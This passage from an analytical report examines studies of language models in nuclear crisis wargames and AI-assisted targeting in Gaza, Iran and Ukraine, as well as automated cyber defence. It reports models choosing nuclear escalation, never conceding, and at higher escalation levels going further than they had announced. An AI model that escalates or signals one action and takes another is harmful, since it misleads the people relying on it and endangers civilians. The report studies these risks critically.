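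GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for targeting. Of the expert teams that showed restraint in the first move, 65% acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73% to 86% of the simulated teams. The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that language models are more warlike than people.

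The models were poor imitations of people in other ways. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and telling a model that every member of the team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices. Models became more aggressive when they had to write out a longer discussion before deciding. Using them to predict how a particular group of officials would behave could badly mislead a planner.

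The experts' advice on the AI weapon did not change significantly when the organisers described the weapon as more or less accurate, or its crew as better or worse trained. With 48 teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But if real officials also paid little attention to such information, their approval would be a weak safeguard.

### A nuclear crisis played by newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play crisis games between two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the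 announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne placed these on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only verbal descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the model whose choice had been replaced was told that the action was an accident.

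In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike (450 on the scale). This figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a strike on a military target. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its choices more extreme. In 268 cases where one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

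| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win columns leave out games in which a model played itself.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at 175 in the longer games, the level at which a state moves nuclear weapons forward, and at 900 in the games with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on the nineteenth ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

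Payne concludes that a model which seems safe in one test may be dangerous under a different time limit. The warning is sound, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. The games with deadlines used different stories, several of them more alarming. In one, the models read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In Schelling's terms, that makes being struck first (S) far worse than starting the war (F), so striking would also be the better choice under his formula, even if the chance of an attack were fairly low. However, Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early versions of this story without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

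A final turn also removes the main reason for restraint, because nobody can retaliate after the game ends. A real government that launched nuclear weapons on the last day of an ultimatum would still face the enemy's surviving forces the next day.

The scoring encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a one-sided attack could count as a victory. The models were not given the value of each action, but they received updated territory after every turn and could have learned that escalation tended to increase it.

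These rules also affect Payne's most striking result. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that conceding usually lost ground in this game.

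The models also pulled back more often than the result implies. They chose "Return to Start Line", which meant withdrawing all forces to their positions before the crisis, 45 times, or about 7% of their choices. Payne scores this as zero, neither escalation nor concession, but in a real crisis many diplomats would see it as a major step towards peace.

The models' announcements were unreliable, which would make a real crisis harder to calm. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's early signals would have misjudged the later ones, when a mistake was most dangerous.

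### Asking the same question five times

Payne's 21 games were too few to measure how much a model's choices vary by chance. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI measured this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) by putting every question to every model five times. The benchmark contains 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. The researchers produced 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. Eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 answers.

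In the escalation scenarios, models chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. A model choosing at random would have picked one of the two 40% of the time. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

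This seems to contradict Payne, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the explanation is that Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. If a player has a chance p of using nuclear weapons at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one use in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Gemini's rate in the benchmark was 1.9%, the highest of the eight models. If each decision were independent, that rate would give a 54% chance of at least one nuclear use over 40 decisions, such as two players taking 20 turns each. In a real crisis each move affects the next, but a small risk per decision can still become large over a long confrontation. Differences in the rules and stories probably account for much of the remaining gap.

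When the escalation questions were each asked five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of them, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that chose nuclear use most often.

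The country being advised made a large difference. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest rate. Some of this difference may be reasonable because countries have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the hand-reviewed answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That test used different scenarios and models and covered more than nuclear weapons, so both results can be right. Neither shows which countries' officials would generally receive the most dangerous advice.

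Restraint in one kind of decision did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, yet it turned down arms control in 69% of its answers. A ministry that tested a model only on crises could therefore misjudge how it would respond to questions about a treaty.

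### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes to a question can make a model more aggressive, other changes might make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 by repeating the scenario in Rivera and colleagues' game that starts without an attack. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change.

A model's *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely next word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 made the model's output more predictable and cut the average escalation score by 48%. With the temperature left at 1, an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%. A general instruction to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28%, while a short summary of research on escalation barely helped.

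Nuclear attacks fell to zero with the instruction to consider de-escalation, from an average of 0.08 per country per game, or about six in all ten games. Other violent actions fell by more than 80%, which is stronger evidence of the instruction's effect because nuclear attacks were already rare. But escalation still increased over the 14 days, and the average score on the final day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the instruction.

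Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because even officials without technical training can make a model less likely to escalate. Their results weaken the claim that escalation is unavoidable in language models, but they also show how easily a user could push a model toward escalation. An adviser who wanted a strike could ask the model to think about the dangers of appearing weak, then present its answer as independent analysis.

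Instructions can also have unintended effects. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the president's three priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included these priorities. It may have given most weight to the first, as the order of the list implied it should.

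A model can also score lower on escalation without giving better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended talks would score very well even if the country it advised lost its territory. Because of its restraint, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model, although Payne's scoring exaggerated the disadvantage of holding back. Lowering the temperature, which Jensen and colleagues set to 1, would probably have reduced the disagreement between runs in the benchmark, but a model could still give the same bad recommendation every time, and that consistency would make it easier to trust.

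### How far the games resemble a crisis

Language models learn partly from novels, film scripts and Cold War histories, so a model given a tense nuclear stand-off may continue it the way such stories usually go. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. The models may still have treated the scene as fiction, because countries called Red and Purple clearly suggest that it is invented. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, stressing that the players were only role-playing did not significantly change the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is some evidence that the worry is exaggerated, at least for older models.

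Payne's game gave the models characters to play. One state's leader was unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk and a style described as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini later wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used intentionally. Payne reads this as a sign that Gemini understood the strategic value of seeming irrational, but Gemini was at least partly repeating its script. Payne answers the concern about scripts by noting that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive habits in either role. This is a good reason to think the models differ from one another, though it does not show how any of them would behave without a character to play.

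The list of options can also make a model more likely to choose force. Four of the five escalation options in the benchmark involved threatening or using force, and none allowed a model to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of these limits by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions and letting models propose something else. Models chose it in 19% of their answers about escalation and 39% of their other answers. On arms control questions, every model that chose it proposed cooperating on certain conditions, so some models probably refused to cooperate because the original questions had no middle option.

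However, at least one of the two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 proposals to the answer that the same model had usually given before, so the added option did not reveal a hidden preference for peace. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. Most of the 40 proposals combined the original options or attached conditions to them.

Wording can change a model's answer even when the options stay the same. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.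 Two allies could therefore get different advice in the same crisis because their models reasoned in different languages.

League and Dawson ran their own game with AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know." Possible sources include the training data, later safety training, and the game's story, options and scoring. Most of these games changed several of these at once.

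Even a perfectly designed game would lack a human standard for judging models' decisions about nuclear use, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis with another nuclear power. That record may reflect a strong prohibition, good luck or both, and nobody knows how often leaders would use nuclear weapons in repeated crises. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from experts, and the game that Lamparth and colleagues gave to experts had no nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues cite historical research that found heavier use of computers in earlier wargames made nuclear use more likely, but the players in those games did not face real destruction.

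### Choices and speed

Apart from RAND's game, these studies measure what players choose and show little about the danger of choosing too fast. Payne's game set deadlines in turns, and the program waited for both models to choose before it carried out either move. The benchmark had no clock either. Payne's accidents come closest to the theory of inadvertent escalation, since a side could go further than it meant to and its opponent could not tell that this was unintended. But Payne set the chance of an accident in advance, at 5%, 10% or 15% depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, so the games do not show how often automated forces would have such accidents.

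Language models are also unlikely to be used to return fire within seconds. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 for each side per turn, which would take a person almost five minutes to read. Language models are more likely to advise officials who have hours to decide how to respond after a clash between faster machines, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even without controlling a weapon, a model could do harm by listing a nuclear threat among the sensible options for a tired official who asks only once.

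## Surveillance and targeting systems in current wars

Israel, the United States and Ukraine already use software in war to find targets, and its mistakes can kill people. Outsiders learn about this use from official statements, anonymous officers, leaked documents and their own calculations, which are not equally reliable.

### From phone records to a list of names

To find members of an armed group in a city, an army starts with people it already believes to be members. It collects data on them, such as whom they call, which chat groups they belong to, and how often they change phones or addresses. Engineers train a model on these examples, and the model scores every resident by how closely their data resemble the suspected members' data. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a possible target. Other programs match each name to a phone and a home, and alert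 an officer when the phone arrives there.

Software can assess places too. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Israeli programs compared years of satellite images of Gaza to find small changes in farmland. One looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the paper that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

Errors can enter at every step. A fighter's cousin may be mistaken for a fighter because the two call many of the same people. Location data show where a phone is, but people in wartime lend, lose and swap phones. If 90% of the names were right and 90% of the phones were still with their presumed owners, the army would be following the right person in only about 81% of cases.

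### How a small error rate fills a list with civilians

Fighters are usually a small part of a population, so even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more wrong names than right ones. Suppose 10,000 of a city's 1,000,000 people are fighters. A system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It lists 9,000 fighters and 49,500 other people, so only about 15% of the names are correct. In general,

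share of the list that is correct = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (here 1%), h is the share of fighters the system catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. All the figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters caught | Fighters missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is correct |
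|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,700 | 300 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Medium | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 75% |
| Very high | 3,000 | 7,000 | 198 | 94% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 3,000 fighters and 47,520 civilians, or nearly 16 civilians for each extra fighter. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, because this can't be determined from the scores alone. In a 2023 lecture quoted in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the head of an Israeli military AI centre said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

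Independent checks can improve a list without losing as many fighters. Suppose a separate source confirms 90% of the real fighters on the medium list and mistakenly confirms 5% of the others. The list shrinks to 8,100 fighters and 2,475 others, so 77% of it is correct. A second check of the same quality raises that to 98%. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, since an informant's report that merely repeats a conclusion drawn from the phone data adds no information.

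### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system assesses people, while Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical targets. Much of the public account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Abraham. By their account, it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Three people familiar with the systems later described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post, which strengthens the claim that it rated people, although the two groups of sources may overlap.

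The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, the army let them act on Lavender's lists. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. Because the sample came from people the system had already selected, the 90% corresponds to the last column of the table above. That would be an impressive result, because if 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly flagged only about one in 600 of the residents who did not belong on the list.

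There are good reasons to doubt that the whole list was so accurate. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with Lavender's data team said that the training data had included civil defence workers. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a looser definition of an operative included police officers. A check at one threshold is weak evidence of the accuracy of names added at a lower one, which are usually the least certain.

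The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and denies that the system is a list of people eligible for attack. Under the IDF's rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The rules do not allow an attack based only on a suggestion from either system.

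The two sides disagree more about what officers did than about the software. One unit can use a ranked database for research while another uses the same database as a target list. Israeli officials had described these tools in bolder terms before the controversy. According to the Post, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The IDF's statement is good evidence of its written rules, but it has no figures on how often units followed them in the first weeks of the war.

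### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other accounts differ from his.

| Account | Reported check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham | About 20 seconds for junior targets, then a check on expected civilian deaths | Anonymous officers |
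| Washington Post | From three minutes to five hours, but at times only that the target was male | Anonymous people familiar with the systems |
| IDF | Independent examination by an analyst and approval by an officer, with no time given | Official statement |

Kahn and colleagues state in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They cite the Post and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. The Post's findings are more mixed. They make it unlikely that 20 seconds was the general rule, but the Post also reports that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, so B. may have described his own unit accurately.

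The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a 20-second review for "time constrained" targets, which a force must hit quickly or lose. The length of the review does not show whether it followed hours of earlier work on the same person or was the only check anyone made.

The number of independent sources probably mattered more than the time spent on each review. The Post reports that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender. The army cut this to one when the war began, and some soldiers used none. In the invented example above, 98% of the names would be correct with two sources, 77% with one and 15% with none. The real figures for Gaza are unknown, but a quick approval based on two sound sources could easily be safer than a long review of the phone data alone.

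Longer checks would have slowed the bombing. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes each and 185,000 hours at five hours each. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli targeting centre around the clock. If all of them had worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, they would have needed about 51 days to give every name a five-hour check. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army had to live with the errors.

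B. said the checks became shorter after staff saw that Lavender was usually right. That resembles automation bias, but short checks were also the unit's procedure. The Israeli experiment that found no automation bias let each participant decide whether to approve a strike, whereas an officer instructed to check only the target's sex has much less chance to be cautious.

### The number of bystanders an attack could kill

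A strike on a correctly identified fighter can still kill the fighter's family or neighbours. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. Abraham's article, in the AI Incident Database, quotes an American general as saying that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually and that its rules forbid approving strikes by category.

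Software helped estimate how many people were in danger. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a simple formula for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The formula divided the number of mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the screen turned green, and a commander could consider bombing.

This formula can badly undercount families. Suppose 480 of a district's 1,000 residents have stayed, and half of them are children without phones or adults whose batteries are dead. The system counts 240 phones and shows that 24% of residents remain, when the true figure is 48%. The soldier thought that calling people to ask if they were home would have been slower but more accurate.

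There is some evidence about these systems beyond testimony. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the organisation found in May 2024 in the code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had apparently posted them by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking people's movements and predicting civilian harm. They are evidence that such systems existed, but not that anyone used them to justify a particular strike.

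### Maven's staffing figures and the war with Iran

Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 support staff, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. Sensors and communications also improved in the two decades between them, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. The comparison also does not show whether the smaller team endangered more civilians.

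A small team also has less time for each target. In the 2026 war, US forces struck about 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. A team of 20 working all 96 hours without sleep would have had 1,920 person-hours, or less than one per target. US Central Command had many more people, and planners can prepare targets before a war. But an armed force that replaces analysts with software also loses people who might have noticed that a building had changed.

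Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively and that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. The claim about speed is plausible and fits the number of strikes. Neither the speed nor the number of strikes shows how many targets were correctly identified.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

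The Pentagon has investigated, and journalists have described its findings through officials and leaks. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays American coverage, gives a sequence of failures:

- US intelligence had classified the site as a military facility years earlier.
- Commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed. By 2018, brightly coloured walls and a football pitch were visible.
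- An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.
- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Each side had apparently relied on the other to check the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation and adds another cause, staffing cuts that had weakened the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians. The headline overstates the findings, which list overreliance on AI as one of several causes.

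Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state media report based on CNN's reporting, puts more blame on commanders. It states that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings were in a database and Maven did not display them. But staff who wrongly expected a warning made a different mistake from commanders who received one and went ahead.

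These accounts attribute the error mainly to old data, poor procedure and people. They do not describe a neural network mistaking a picture of a school for a barracks. But the Maven software recommended the site, according to a Bloomberg report cited by EconoTimes. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. Software makes such a mistake more dangerous when it quickly turns old records into recommendations and people assume that somebody has checked any record it doesn't flag. If 1% of the records behind 2,000 targets were wrong, 20 strikes would hit the wrong place.

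Planners usually choose the targets for a war's first day in advance, so a lack of time may not explain this strike. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, but the person may not have known about the football pitch.

Outsiders still cannot check the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Pentagon advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) from Crust News, a partisan site relaying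 Bloomberg.

### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, armed forces automate the end of an attack because that is where a pilot is most likely to lose the drone. Radio signals weaken with distance, and a drone nearing its target gets closer to the enemy's jammers and farther from its pilot. For transmitters of equal power in open air, the jammer's signal is stronger than the pilot's by a factor of

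(distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong. Real equipment and terrain change the figure, but the closer jammer still has an advantage. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

Terminal guidance lets a drone keep steering towards its target even if the link to its pilot fails. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it, and software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame. Under the Pentagon's definition, this drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The case is less clear if smoke hides the vehicle and the software then locks on to a similar one nearby that nobody chose.

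The pilot also loses the chance to call off the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from the target takes another 25 seconds to reach it. Someone walking at a normal pace covers more than 35 metres in that time, enough to enter the area of the explosion. That risk is small around an isolated tank at the front and much larger on a village street.

Ukraine also uses decision-support systems, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations (Kahn and colleagues). Reuters (2026) reports that armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran. An opinion column in The Jerusalem Post argues that machines at the front already make tactical decisions, such as choosing a route, tracking a target and guiding the final approach, within limits that a commander sets.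 The column gives no figures for how often they do so or how often they are wrong.

Mistakes by such drones would be hard to investigate because the explosion destroys the drone, and the jamming that made its autonomy necessary also cuts off the video of its last seconds. A force could learn more by testing its drones against jammers on a range with civilian vehicles placed among the military targets.

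A force can sometimes counter jamming without making its drones autonomous, if it accepts other drawbacks to keep a person in the decision. Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot break that link, so the pilot keeps control to the end, but the cable adds weight and limits where the drone can go.

### Speed, precision and the rules of engagement

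The evidence that targeting software saves time is fairly strong, because officials and critics agree that it does. According to the Post, the IDF said in a press release on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. Over 26 days, that is about one every three minutes, close to the American rate in Iran. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). An Israeli officer quoted by the Associated Press (2025) credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness".

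The claim that the software also spares civilians has much less support. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. They might have, since software can find a tunnel entrance that an analyst would miss, and supporters argue that a shorter war kills fewer people. B. criticised the system but trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which echoes Arkin's argument for machines that feel no anger. But in its statement the IDF did not compare strikes with and without the tools. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, called it a "game-changer" for pace but doubted that it was one for quality.

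A focus on data can also weaken other kinds of intelligence. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the emphasis on AI was a major reason Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 surprised Israel. An experienced analyst had found the plans for the attack but could not get a meeting with her unit's leaders in time. The commanders had disagreed with those leaders, so they may partly be defending their own position.

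Death tolls cannot settle the argument about precision. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* used a leaked intelligence database that listed about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably dead by May 2025. The overall toll was then about 53,000, so the named militants made up 17% of it. The IDF did not initially dispute the findings but rejected them three weeks later. The database omits fighters the army could not identify by name, which would make the civilian share too high, while bodies missing from the overall toll could make it too low. More importantly, the toll includes deaths from every kind of weapon, whether or not software suggested the target.

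Even complete figures for AI-assisted strikes would mix the effects of the software with those of the rules, which could matter far more than the software's error rate. In a hypothetical campaign, an army bombs 1,000 homes, correctly identifies 90% of its targets, and kills five bystanders per strike. It kills 5,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly identified men, a total of 5,100 civilians. Perfect software would reduce that total only to 5,000 if the number of strikes stayed the same. A rule that cut the average to one bystander per strike would reduce it to 1,100, even with the original software.

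The software could still cause harm, because an army might never have found 1,000 homes to bomb without it. One of Abraham's sources said that when officers called off an attack, they moved to the next name, since "the targets never end". This is the loss of restraint that Shereshevsky fears. But another source said the army stopped bombing junior militants at home after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, the supply of bombs limited the attacks even though the list was still long. This officer's dates conflict with the claim that the army approved using Lavender's lists only two weeks into the war, so the sources disagree about when the practice peaked.

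Experts in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attribute the destruction in Gaza to deliberate human decisions. People chose the threshold, the number of sources and the permitted civilian deaths, but the large number of targets the software made available may have influenced those choices. They changed the rules and expanded their use of the software in the same weeks after the same attack, so the timing doesn't show whether the software had this effect.

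To separate the two, investigators would need to compare strikes from the same period and under the same rules, some with a software recommendation and some without. For each strike, they would need to know the score, the threshold, the evidence the reviewer saw, and who was in the building. They would also need the recommendations that officers rejected, since they cannot tell from a list of completed strikes how often a person stopped one. Armed forces could collect most of this information during operations, but neither Israel nor the United States has published such records.

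## Automated cyber defence and the risk of hitting the wrong party

Armed forces and companies accept automation more readily for defending computer networks than for choosing whom to bomb. An intruder's program can copy files or spread to other machines in seconds, so a defence that waits for an analyst may act too late. Mistakes also usually do less harm. If software blocks an innocent user's connection, an analyst can restore it a few minutes later, usually before anyone has come to harm. People therefore tend to be "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the software and can intervene but don't approve each action.

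These reasons justify mild responses better than strong ones, and they largely fail once software acts on a computer that belongs to somebody else.

### From an alert to a counterattack

| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Can defenders undo it? | Must they know who attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | The analyst loses time | Nothing to undo | No |
| Block a connection | A legitimate user loses access | Yes, within minutes | No |
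| Isolate a machine | Everyone who relies on the machine loses its services | Yes, but not the harm done meanwhile | No |
| Patch software | The patch may break other programs | Often, but sometimes only by hand | No |
| Act inside another party's network | A stranger may lose data or services | Often not | Yes, if the aim is to stop or punish the attacker |

The rule given earlier for striking a possible launcher also applies here. If a response prevents harm L when the alarm is right and causes harm c when it is wrong, the software should act only if the probability that the alarm is right is above

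c / (c + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that L, the harm from failing to stop a real attack, is 100 units. If wrongly blocking a connection does 1 unit of harm, software should block it whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If wrongly isolating a busy server does 50 units, the threshold rises to about 33%. If wiping a stranger's server does 10,000 units, the threshold rises to about 99%, and this applies to identifying the server's owner as well as detecting the attack.

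Automated defence software can do irreversible harm even when it acts only on its own network. If it wrongly disconnects a hospital's drug-ordering computer, an analyst can reconnect the machine in a minute, but patients may already have waited hours. Patches can also do lasting damage. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

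American law allows organisations to monitor and defend their own systems but not to act against an attacker's, Lawfare explains. Aspen Digital, part of an American policy institute, considers a trap that wipes the memory of any computer used to steal a file. The victim gives no command after the theft, but a private company that set such a trap without government authorisation would still probably break the law.

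Governments have more freedom and have sometimes used it to help victims. *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (Herpig, 2021) describes how the FBI obtained a warrant and remotely deleted backdoors that hackers operating from China had left on American servers. Microsoft had released a patch on 2 March 2021, but hundreds of computers still had the backdoors at the end of the month. In January 2021, German police helped to quarantine the Emotet malware on victims' machines, although some scholars argued that the police had no legal power to do so.

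Neither operation needed a reaction within seconds, because the malicious software would still have been there a week later. The police were also removing it from victims' computers, so they did not have to prove who had put it there, as they would have before a counterattack.

### An attack through a hospital's server

*Attribution* means establishing who carried out an attack. Blocking an attack automatically can be a good decision even without attribution. Suppose an intruder in one country takes over a poorly protected hospital server in a second country and uses it to attack a power company in a third. The power company's software detects only the hospital's address. Blocking that address stops the attack, at least until the intruder switches to another machine, and the hospital loses only its connection to the power company.

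If the software is also allowed to disable the source of an attack, it will disable the hospital's server. Doctors may lose test results and drug orders, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. The intruder loses one hijacked machine and may replace it within minutes. The software correctly identified the attack and the address it came from, so better detection would not prevent this harm.

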